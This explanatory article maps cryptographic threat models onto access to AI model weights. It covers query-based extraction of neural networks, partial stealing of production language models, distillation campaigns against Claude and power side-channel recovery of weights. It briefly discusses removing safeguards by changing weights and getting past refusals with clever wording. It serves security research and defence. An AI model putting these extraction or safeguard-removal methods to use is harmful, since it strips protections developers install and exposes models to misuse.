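# Cryptographic threat models and what access to an AI model's weights allows

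## Three levels of access, in cryptography and for AI models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants from a system and what the attacker has to work with. Cryptography, the study of techniques for protecting information against adversaries, has unusually exact threat models and sorts attackers largely by access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to a device and see its outputs. An attacker with gray-box access can also measure stray signals, such as the power the device draws, and one with white-box access has the whole running program. AI security researchers have borrowed these terms because the public's access to AI models also varies. A company may let people chat with a model on its own servers, or it may publish the model as a file that anyone can download.

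Such a file consists mostly of weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of simple connected units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, example by example, until the outputs become useful. Together with the architecture (the plan of which units connect to which), the weights fully determine what the model computes. Inference means running a finished model on an input to produce an output. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. Developers use it, among other things, to install safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help: trained refusals, filters that screen questions and answers, or gaps in the model's knowledge created by leaving material out of the training data.

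Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. This difference determines which attacks are possible and how many resources they require. It also raises the question of whether a developer could publish a working model and still withhold something.

### How cryptographers specify an attacker

Until the early 1980s cryptographers had no agreed way to state what a cipher should achieve. A proposed scheme earned some trust if clever people tried to break it for long enough and failed. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates the change to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined message privacy mathematically and proved that a particular scheme met the definition, assuming that certain problems are hard to compute.

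Later definitions share a form, which Katz and Lindell give in their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023): a scheme is secure if no attacker with a specified power can achieve a specified break. Power means both the actions open to the attacker and the computing time available, so a full specification names a goal, a level of access and a limit on computing time. It deliberately leaves out the attacker's strategy, since nobody can foresee what an attacker will think of.

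The accepted security goal for a cipher is that an attacker who sees the encrypted text can compute nothing about the message from it. When Katz and Lindell ask students what makes a cipher secure, a common first answer is that nobody can find the key, but a cipher that ignores its key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. A common next answer is that nobody can find the message, but a cipher that reveals nine tenths of every message meets that one. It is easy to make a similar mistake with AI models by treating secrecy of the weights as the whole goal. A developer may keep the weights perfectly secret while the model gives harmful help to anyone who words the request cleverly.

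A security game turns the attacker's goal, access and budget into a contest with a score. For example, such a game can be defined for AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which web browsers use every day. AES is a block cipher. It uses a secret key to turn one 128-bit block into another, and anyone with the same key can reverse the step. In the game Rogaway describes for block ciphers, the attacker queries an oracle, a device that returns a function's outputs without showing how it computes them. *Formal Models for Cryptography* compares the oracle to tamper-proof hardware. The attacker can feed it values but cannot get at the key inside.

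The game comes in two versions. In the real version, the oracle holds a random secret key and returns the AES encryption of whatever block the attacker submits. In the random version, the oracle ignores AES and answers from a random permutation, in effect a shuffled list that pairs every possible block with some other block. The attacker submits blocks, choosing each one in the light of the earlier answers, and then has to guess which version is running, with 1 for real and 0 for random. The score is the attacker's advantage:

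advantage = Pr[guess is 1 in the real version] − Pr[guess is 1 in the random version]

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0. An advantage of 0.9 is very high, and one of 2^−40, about one in a trillion, is barely better than guessing.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can almost always win. The attacker asks for the encryption of two blocks, then tries every possible key to see whether any reproduces both answers. In the real version some key does, and in the random version almost certainly none does, so the advantage is very close to 1. But even the shortest AES keys have 2^128 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years. Claims of security therefore assume a limit on the attacker's computing. Theorists often limit how fast the attacker's running time may grow as the key gets longer. Rogaway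 prefers to report the advantage for a concrete attacker and let users decide what is tolerable. I think most practitioners would agree that concrete numbers suit AI models better, since people want to know how many queries or dollars an attack takes.

Rogaway defends the assumption that the attacker can submit any block, although few real eavesdroppers can. He argues that AES appears to withstand even this attacker, and that designers can build simple, provably sound systems on a cipher this strong.

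### Black, gray and white boxes

The attacker in this game knows exactly how AES works. That assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose 1883 rules for military ciphers required that the method be able to "fall into the hands of the enemy without inconvenience". In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that security should rest on the key alone. Katz and Lindell give three reasons for this. A key of a hundred or so bits is easier to hide than a program thousands of times larger, which an insider can leak or an outsider can reconstruct. If the key gets out, its owners can replace it far more easily than they could replace the program. And everyone in a large organisation can run the same program with different keys. Most cryptographers now go further and want the algorithm published, so that experts other than its designers can look for flaws.

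What an attacker can access beyond the public algorithm depends on where the cipher runs. Suppose a company keeps an AES key on a locked server that encrypts whatever customers send. The customers have black-box access, meaning they see only inputs and outputs, and the oracle game describes this exactly.

Gray-box access is black-box access plus partial information, such as how much power a device uses as it encrypts. An attacker who holds a smart card, the kind of chip found in payment cards, can measure how its power use rises and falls as it encrypts with a stored key. Katz and Lindell recount that such measurements were enough to work out the keys of ciphers with valid security proofs. The proofs didn't cover this attack because they assumed that the attacker had only an oracle.

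An attacker with white-box access holds the program that contains the key and can run it, inspect it and change it. For example, a film-streaming program may hold a key on the laptop of a customer who controls the machine and may be the attacker. Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002), who introduced the white-box model, pointed out that the key has to be in memory at some moment, when it can be seen with a simple debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, by Chow, Eisen and colleagues, describes the attacker as having "total visibility" into the software. This attacker can read the key directly from an ordinary copy of AES. Some researchers therefore try to scramble the program so thoroughly that the key stays hidden, but this has a poor record so far for standard ciphers.

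### The same levels for deployed models

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges ways of sharing a model on a scale, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to download. Most steps on the scale correspond to one of the cryptographic levels.

A chat service gives black-box access, or arguably a little less, because the company usually puts its own instructions and filters between the user and the model. The company can also record every query, limit the number of queries and close an account, while the oracle in a security game does none of these things.

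An API (application programming interface) lets customers' programs send requests to the model directly. If the API returns only text, access is still black-box. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every candidate token. An API that returns some of those probabilities gives gray-box access, because they reveal much more about the weights than the chosen token does. Response times can also reveal information.

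Some companies also sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, the company uses them to train the model on its own machines, and the customer then queries the altered model. This arrangement fits none of the three levels, because the customer changes the weights without seeing them. It also has no obvious counterpart in cryptography, where users have no reason to want a slightly altered version of a cipher such as AES.

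A model that runs on the user's own phone or laptop is like the streaming program. Its weights sit in the memory of a machine the user controls, so the user has white-box access unless special hardware prevents this. Making weights downloadable gives everyone white-box access permanently. As Bengio and colleagues note, hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made, and the developer cannot make the people who hold them install a later fix.

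The models open to this kind of access are not far behind the best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts only released models, found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For skill at cyberattack and defence, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put the lag at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open models.

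Someone who steals a closed model's weights gains white-box access, just like someone who downloads an open-weight model. The stolen model would probably be stronger, and its developer might never learn of the theft. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they doubted that AI data centres could stop the best-resourced attackers.

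Outside these well-known services, attackers often have less access than researchers assume. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. The team concluded that academic papers tend to assume too much access, for instance more queries than companies would allow. They did not recruit people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, so the survey is better evidence about companies' in-house systems than about public chatbots. It has little bearing on open-weight models, because the attacker's access to those is not in dispute.

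Machine-learning papers also use the colours more loosely than cryptographers do. They often call an attacker "gray-box" if the attacker knows part of the system, such as the architecture but not the weights, even if nothing has leaked from the running model. Black-box attackers may also have some background knowledge. Those in the survey paper by Grosse and colleagues know roughly what kind of data the model handles. A cryptographer would count the architecture as part of the public algorithm, which Kerckhoffs's principle assumes every attacker knows, and would keep "gray-box" for leakage from an implementation, which for a model means timing, power use, output probabilities or a few internal values. The cryptographic usage is more useful for deployed models because a developer can control what an interface reveals much more easily than what an attacker already knows.

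### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

A cipher is a public program that uses a small secret key, whereas nearly the whole program of a closed model is secret. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about sixty billion times as much space as a 128-bit key.

The reasons behind Kerckhoffs's principle do not carry over to AI models, even if one treats the architecture, which is often public, as the algorithm and the weights as the key. The weights are far too large to guard like a short key, and every server that answers users needs a copy. The owner also cannot replace them quickly, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. Even replacing them would help little, because old weights still work as well as before for whoever has them, whereas an old key opens none of the messages sent after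 two parties change it. The same weights also serve all customers, so one leak exposes everything at once.

An attacker can also learn more from a model's outputs than from a cipher's. A good block cipher produces outputs that look random, so an attacker can collect a great many of them without learning anything useful. A model's outputs have to be informative because they are the product, and each one is a small sample of the behaviour that someone copying the model wants to reproduce.

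The attacker's aim differs as well. Karapetyan's *Review of White-box Implementations of AES Block Cipher and Known Attacks* assumes that white-box attackers on a cipher can change the program's execution at will, but they usually do so to extract the key. The altered AES is worthless in itself because it no longer decrypts anybody's messages. An altered model, however, can be worth more to an attacker than the original. If it keeps its skills and loses its refusals, the attacker has succeeded without learning a secret, so a defence that only hid the weights' values would not address this attack.

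So "white-box access" to a model bundles three powers that are worth keeping apart:

- **Reading** is seeing the weights and the intermediate values of a computation. From these an attacker can calculate how a small change to an input would shift the output.
- **Running** is getting outputs from a copy under one's own control, as often as one can pay for the computing, with nobody watching and with the freedom to rewind and try again.
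- **Modifying** is changing the weights, the internal values or the surrounding code. Bengio and colleagues list several ways that malicious users do this to open-weight models, including fine-tuning for harmful uses and deleting the code that blocks them.

Someone can have one of these powers, to read, run or modify a model, without having the others. A fine-tuning API lets customers modify a model, within limits, without reading it. A chat service lets them run one under the provider's supervision. A thief who stole the weights but had too few chips could read them but barely run the model, while a sealed device would, if the seal held, let its owner run a model without reading or modifying it. Anyone proposing a way to release a model safely has to specify which of the three powers it withholds.

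### Four goals at three levels

Four goals cover most of what attackers want from a model. Copying includes extraction, which recovers the weights or an equivalent set, and distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. Crafted inputs are ones designed to make a model fail, such as a photograph with faint added noise that an image classifier mislabels. Removing safeguards means getting harmful help that the developer tried to prevent. Prediction means finding out in advance what someone else's model will do in a given situation.

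| Goal | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Imitation by distillation; exact extraction in limited cases | Some weights or design details from leaked values | Nothing left to do |
| Crafted inputs | Possible by trial and error, or by borrowing from another model | Usually fewer queries | Direct calculation from the weights |
| Removing safeguards | Bypass only, request by request | Bypass only, unless the service sells fine-tuning | Lasting removal by changing the weights |
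| Prediction | Trials on the live service, in the developer's view | The same, plus the odds of other answers | Private rehearsal on an identical copy |

The row on safeguards understates the largest difference between the levels of access. A wording that gets past a chat service's refusals works for some requests, and the company can notice it and fix the problem. But someone who changes the weights has a different model, which the developer can't update.

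## Recovering a model from its answers alone

An attacker who can only query a closed model cannot edit its weights to remove its safeguards, and so first has to rebuild the model from its answers. How feasible that is depends on what counts as a copy.

Exact extraction recovers every weight as the developer stored it. Functionally equivalent extraction recovers a network that returns the same raw output as the original for every input, even if its weights differ. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks functionally equivalent extraction as the most challenging task in the field. Distillation only trains a second model to behave like the original on the inputs that matter to the attacker.

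A functionally equivalent copy is nearly as useful as the original file, since its holder can read, run and modify it. Exact weights would add only minor conveniences, such as applying an update that someone else computed for the original file. A distilled model may have most of the original's skills, and its maker has full white-box access to it, but it is a different model with its own mistakes. Studying it can be a poor way to predict how the original would respond to an unusual input.

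Queries alone can never achieve exact extraction, and a network with a single neuron is enough to show why.

### How kinks reveal the weights

The most successful attacks target networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum z through the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron is active when z is positive. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the network is a linear function of its input. Its graph therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where some neuron switches.

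Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

f(x) = 3·relu(2x − 4)

The attacker does not know the numbers 3, 2 and −4 and can only ask for values of f. Asking at x = 0 and x = 1 gives 0 both times, so the function looks flat there. Asking at 5 and 6 gives 18 and 24, a slope of 6. The two straight lines meet at x = 2, so the attacker suspects a kink there and checks with three nearby points:

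[f(2.1) + f(1.9) − 2·f(2)] / 0.1 = (0.6 + 0 − 0) / 0.1 = 6

This quantity is 0 on a straight stretch and equals the change of slope at a kink. The attacker now knows that the slope changes by 6 at x = 2. The network might compute this as 3·relu(2x − 4) or as 6·relu(x − 2), but these are the same function, so no query can distinguish them and the attacker does not need to know which one the network uses.

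In any ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. So does reordering the neurons in a layer, provided the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orderings, and an attacker can pick whichever is convenient.

With several inputs, the attacker measures the change of slope in several directions. For example, if a neuron computes relu(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) and the output multiplies the result by 5, crossing the kink along x₁ changes the slope by 10 and crossing it along x₂ changes the slope by 15. The sizes of the two weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to 3. Moving along both axes at once changes the slope by only 5. If the weights had the same sign, the change would be 25, so they have opposite signs. The position of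 the kink then gives the bias. Cryptographers call the recovered weights, which are correct up to scaling and one overall sign, the neuron's signature.

The overall sign determines which side of the kink the neuron is active on. A flat left side doesn't prove that the neuron is active on the right. In the one-neuron example, 3·relu(2x − 4) equals 3·relu(4 − 2x) + 6x − 12, so a neuron that is active on the left, with a straight line added, has exactly the same graph. In a larger network, other neurons can supply the straight line. The attacker has to find the right sign for every neuron, because a mistake spoils the recovery of later layers.

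Once the attacker has settled the signs, they can calculate the first layer's output for any input and treat the second layer as the first. Kinks from deeper neurons show up from the start, so to sort the kinks, the attacker solves for a candidate set of weights at each one and compares the candidates. Shen and colleagues explain that kinks from the same neuron in the current layer give matching candidates and form large clusters, while kinks from deeper neurons form only small ones. The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can recover it by solving linear equations.

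A good cipher resists this kind of attack, even though its structure is similar to that of a ReLU network. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) compare the two. Both alternate linear and nonlinear steps, but ciphers are designed so that changing a single input bit disturbs many of the nonlinear steps, whereas a small enough change to a ReLU network's input disturbs none of them.

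### From full outputs to bare labels

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov combined these steps in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They argued that model extraction is a codebreaking problem, with the weights as the key. The largest model they extracted had about 100,000 weights and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The attack took under an hour and about three million queries, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) reports that the attack needed 100 times fewer queries than the previous method.

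To find the signs in some networks, the attack had to try every combination in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) introduced an attack that avoids this search and runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows like a fixed power of the network's size instead of exponentially. Its main technique is the "neuron wiggle", a small change to the input in the direction that changes one neuron's value the most. If the neuron is active, the change passes through to the output, and if it is inactive, relu blocks it. The wiggle also changes other neurons' values, which makes the effect harder to isolate, so the method takes a vote over many points.

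They tested this on a network with over a million weights, but took the signatures as given. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) claim the first complete extraction from trained deep networks.

All these attacks need the network's raw numerical outputs, called logits, one for each possible class. Many services return only the winning class, or hard label, such as "cat". With ten classes, each label carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The attacker can still start with one input labelled "cat" and another labelled "dog", and keep halving the distance between them to find where the label flips. The boundary between the two labels also consists of flat pieces, and it bends where it meets a neuron's switching point.

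One bend confines the direction of that neuron's weights to a plane. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under some regularity conditions, a second bend is generally enough to fix the direction for a first-layer neuron.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues turned this geometry into a polynomial-time attack, which they presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025. The theoretical result was important, but the experiments took shortcuts. On trained networks, the team detected when neurons switched by using the network's internal values, which a real attacker could not see. They also did not count the time needed to sort the bends by neuron.

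*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for a network with 64 neurons per layer, the 2025 method would need about two months for the second layer alone. The new method took 4.2 hours using only labels. To decide whether two bends belong to the same neuron, it counts the independent directions among only four vectors, compared with about 128 in the earlier method.

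### Neurons that never switch

All of these attacks must find inputs at which each neuron switches, but Ito and colleagues objected in 2025 that some neurons in trained networks almost never switch. If the example network only received inputs above 3, f(x) would equal 6x − 12, a straight line, and an attacker would find no kink from the neuron. This can easily happen deep in a network, where a neuron's inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons and cover only part of the range.

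The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing, but an always-active neuron feeds the later layers, and leaving it out means those layers are recovered incorrectly. If a neuron never switches, no number of queries will locate its kink. In the team's experiments, the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grew exponentially with depth, so the attack no longer runs in polynomial time on such networks.

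The same paper proposes cross-layer extraction as a remedy. An always-active neuron only adds a linear term to what the next layer receives, and the attacker can work out that term's effect from the next layer's kinks. The copy may have different weights from the original, but it gives the same outputs except on inputs that switch such a neuron off, and queries almost never include those inputs. I don't think the objection still prevents copying the networks tested so far, but it does show that the "polynomial" claim depended on an assumption about how neurons behave.

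In 2026 Ito and colleagues built cross-layer extraction into a complete attack that uses only labels. They also found a way to recover signs without extra queries. At a bend, only the flat piece of boundary on the neuron's active side depends on the neuron's weights, so the angle between weights and boundary varies more on that side. About 50 bends are usually enough to tell the sides apart. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method gave the correct sign for 506 of the 510 neurons tested.

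The complete attack has worked on smaller networks, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. This is only indirect evidence of how well the copies would match on the pictures of digits and clothes that the originals were trained to classify.

Most of these attacks also required the attacker to know the architecture. In 2026, Shen and colleagues showed how to remove this requirement by guessing the number of neurons in a layer, starting at one and counting up. If the guess is too high by three, the list of weights they recover for the next layer ends in exactly three zeros, because the extra neurons have no effect.

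In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) study convolutional networks, which slide a small grid of weights across an image. Each neuron takes input from one patch of the image, so the positions of the nonzero weights reveal the size and spacing of the patches. The team recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels. Keeping the architecture secret therefore does little to protect such networks.

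The networks in all this work are small. LeNet-5, in the table below, is a classic convolutional network for reading digits.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Network | Recovered | Cost or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) | Raw outputs | About 100,000 weights | Equivalent network | 3 million queries, under an hour |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) | Raw outputs | 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Signs only | 30 minutes on 256 processor cores |
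| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Labels | 4 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Signatures for two layers and 26 neurons of the third | 1.8 billion queries for layer two, 4.9 billion for layer three |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Labels | LeNet-5 | Both convolutional layers, 2,550 weights plus biases | 2.1 billion queries, 12.7 hours |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Labels | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | All neurons except inactive or nearly inactive ones | Over 98% agreement |

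The LeNet-5 attack used about 800,000 queries per weight. Even a careless provider would probably notice two billion queries from one customer, most of them meaningless as images. But if the classifier runs inside a device the attacker owns, there may be no such limit on the number of queries.

### One layer of a language model

Large language models are much harder targets. They have many billions of weights. Their inputs are tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker who can only send text cannot change an input by an arbitrarily small amount. Most use smooth functions, which have no kinks, in place of relu. They also combine information from different tokens through a step called attention, which is not piecewise linear either.

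Low precision is another obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, and do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies. The test for a kink subtracts nearly equal numbers. Near 18, for example, standard 16-bit numbers are 1/64 apart, so rounding erases many of the small differences the attacker needs. Larger steps make the differences bigger but may cross several kinks at once.

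The last layer is an exception. At each step a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

logits = W·h

A model might have 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 1,024 numbers in its hidden state, a length called its hidden width. Every list of 50,000 logits the model can produce is a combination of the same 1,024 columns of W.

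For example, suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden width of 2, and W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit always equals the sum of the other two, so all the outputs lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who plots them can conclude that the hidden width is 2.

For a real model, the attacker collects logits for more prompts than the hidden width and arranges them in a table with one row per prompt. The table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, equals the hidden width. The attacker can also recover the final layer W from the table, up to an invertible linear map. For any invertible matrix G, a model with final layer W·G and hidden states G⁻¹·h produces the same logits, since W·G·G⁻¹·h = W·h. This ambiguity is greater than the scaling and reordering of neurons in a ReLU network, because G can mix all the hidden numbers together.

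Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, not the full list of logits, but it let customers raise or lower the odds of tokens they chose. The team could combine these two features to reconstruct the full list, a few tokens at a time. This counts as gray-box access because the API returned probabilities.

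The team recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and confirmed that their hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it, and they estimated that recovering that model's entire final layer would cost under $2,000.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, and OpenAI restricted the combination of features that had made the attack cheap. This made the attack more expensive but did not fully remove the weakness, because the team had also described slower variants that work without probabilities.

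The attack recovered a design detail that OpenAI had kept secret and the model's final layer, but nobody could run a model with these alone. In a model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a hidden width of 10,000, the final layer would hold two billion weights, or 0.2% of the total. Removing that layer exposes the hidden state, up to the unknown G, but many layers of attention and smooth functions produce that state, and the team saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them.

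### Copying the skills instead

A company that wants a competitive model has little need for another company's exact weights if it can acquire the skills of that company's model. Distillation transfers those skills directly, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 the most prominent dispute about copying models was over companies distilling their competitors' models without permission.

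In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which yields worked examples for training. It also had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

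By September the numbers had grown, and Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. Queries like these are hard to tell from ordinary use because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons.

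Three US agencies made broader accusations the same month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Among other things, it alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

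Some of the advisory's details look unreliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The advisory also claims that this data trained two DeepSeek models, one of which, R1, it dates to early 2025, months before GPT-5's release. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain the mismatch, but the advisory does not mention any.

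It is also unclear how much the accused companies gained. A count of exchanges measures how much they asked for, which may differ a lot from how much their models learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure and points out that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse. Learning how to benefit from those outputs is itself a research problem.

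Distillation gets far more from each query than cryptanalysis does. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are about a fourteenth as many as the queries used to recover 2,550 weights of LeNet-5. Each LeNet-5 query returned one label out of ten, while a single answer from Claude can be a page of working code. Providers cannot remove this information from the answers without making the product worse.

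Developers can withhold some of a model's output, most obviously the reasoning it writes before its answer. Anthropic says on a support page that new API accounts can no longer edit the context around a block of reasoning in several of its models, because distillers commonly use such edits. The rule covers all accounts for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives a matching 10- to 100-fold drop for reasoning text. These reductions are large if they last, but they can cover only the distillers that Anthropic has found, and paying customers still receive the final answers.

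The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory goes further and recommends subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. But an honest customer who came under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it.

### How far queries can replace the weights

An attacker with black-box access to a small ReLU network can now learn almost as much as one with white-box access, provided that they can send arbitrary inputs, receive precise outputs and face no strict limit on queries. The attack can succeed even if the network returns only labels, but it then takes far more work. Scrambling a program protects very little when queries reveal the function it computes this completely.

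Someone who can only query a large language model can at most recover its final layer and build a substitute for the rest. The substitute is enough for many purposes. A company that distils a model can read, run and modify the result, and does not have to copy the original's refusals along with its skills. Anthropic's main stated worry is that such models reach the public without comparable safeguards. It accuses Zhipu, another Chinese company, of distilling the cyberattack and defence skills of leading American models.

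The substitute is much less useful to someone who needs to know what the original will do. Biswas and colleagues stress that two models can agree on nearly every test input and still have different weights. Their copies of two very small networks agreed with the originals on 98.9 to 99.9 percent of new inputs. For two networks that classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, agreement fell to 56 and 58 percent, even though the team had used the originals' internal values to build the copies. An attacker who needs a large model's weights needs more than its answers, such as measurements of the hardware that runs it.

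## Leaks between the interface and the weights

A computer running a model draws power, emits radio waves and heat, and takes time to answer. These can all depend on the numbers it is processing, so an attacker who measures them learns information that the model's answers do not contain. Cryptographers call such signals side channels and began using them in the 1990s to extract keys from smart cards. Researchers have since applied the same methods to neural networks.

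### How a sound cipher leaks its key

Early on, AES combines each byte of the input with one byte of the key by exclusive-or, which flips the input's bits wherever the key has a 1. It then looks up the result in a fixed public table called the S-box. Many chips use slightly more power to handle a value with many 1s in its binary form than one with few. The number of 1s is called the value's Hamming weight.

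Suppose an attacker feeds a smart card three known bytes and records its power use during the S-box lookup. The readings below are invented, but the predictions are calculated from the real S-box.

| Input byte | Power reading | 1s predicted if the key byte is 1 | 1s predicted if the key byte is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 | 1 | 7 |
| 13 | 33 | 7 | 1 |
| 0 | 29 | 5 | 5 |

The readings rise and fall exactly with the predictions for a key byte of 1, giving a correlation of 1. For a key byte of 4, the correlation is −0.93. In this method, called correlation power analysis, the attacker computes a column of predictions for each of the 256 possible key bytes and keeps the best match. Real readings are noisy, so the attacker needs more recordings, called traces.

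The attack is effective because it guesses the key one byte at a time. Sixteen bytes with 256 possible values each require at most 4,096 guesses, compared with 2^128 for the whole key at once. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* reports recovering a full AES key from fewer than ten traces in a simulation without noise.

A security proof in the black-box model covers only attackers who submit an input x and receive its encryption E(k, x) under the key k. The smart card's owner also receives L(k, x), where L is a leakage function describing what the power readings reveal. The proof does not cover this attacker, so the attack does not contradict it. Even if AES is as strong as everyone believes, an attacker can recover the key within ten queries if L returns the Hamming weights of the sixteen lookups.

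Research on models often makes the same assumption. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) treats each service as a perfect oracle that leaks nothing through timing or other implementation details. The assumption is harmless in a paper that presents an attack, since extra leakage could only help the attacker, but it would matter a great deal in a claim that a defence is secure.

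### From key bytes to weights

In a neural network, the weights correspond to the key. A chip usually computes a neuron's weighted sum in steps, multiplying one input by one weight and adding the product to a running total. *Double Strike* (2026) describes how an attacker who already knows the earlier weights can guess the next one, predict the new total and compare the prediction with the trace.

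Attackers commonly predict how many bits flip when the new total overwrites the old one. If the total is 5 (0101 in binary) and the next input is 2, a weight of 1 gives 7 (0111) and flips one bit. A weight of 2 gives 9 (1001) and flips two, and a weight of 3 gives 11 (1011) and flips three. After enough different inputs, only the right weight's predictions still match the measurements. The attacker then moves on to the next weight and, eventually, the next layer.

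In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extracted weights from a model running on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer of the kind built into robots and smart cameras. They held an electromagnetic probe near the chip while it ran a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights. Recording took ten days, and the hardest weights needed up to 20 million traces. They report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, at about six minutes per weight. At that speed, one machine would need over eleven years to extract a million weights, although many machines could share the work.

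The network had random weights instead of trained ones. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, the attack also used the true values of all earlier weights when it recovered each new one, so its mistakes could not build up.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack on Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in recent Nvidia chips. These circuits multiply the same weight by many inputs at once, and the team added up the predicted power for all of them, which cut the number of traces needed from millions to a few hundred thousand or fewer. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano by setting most of the inputs to zero, so that each total depended on only one unknown weight. An attacker cannot do that to a language model, because it turns each token into a fixed list of numbers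 before the first layer.

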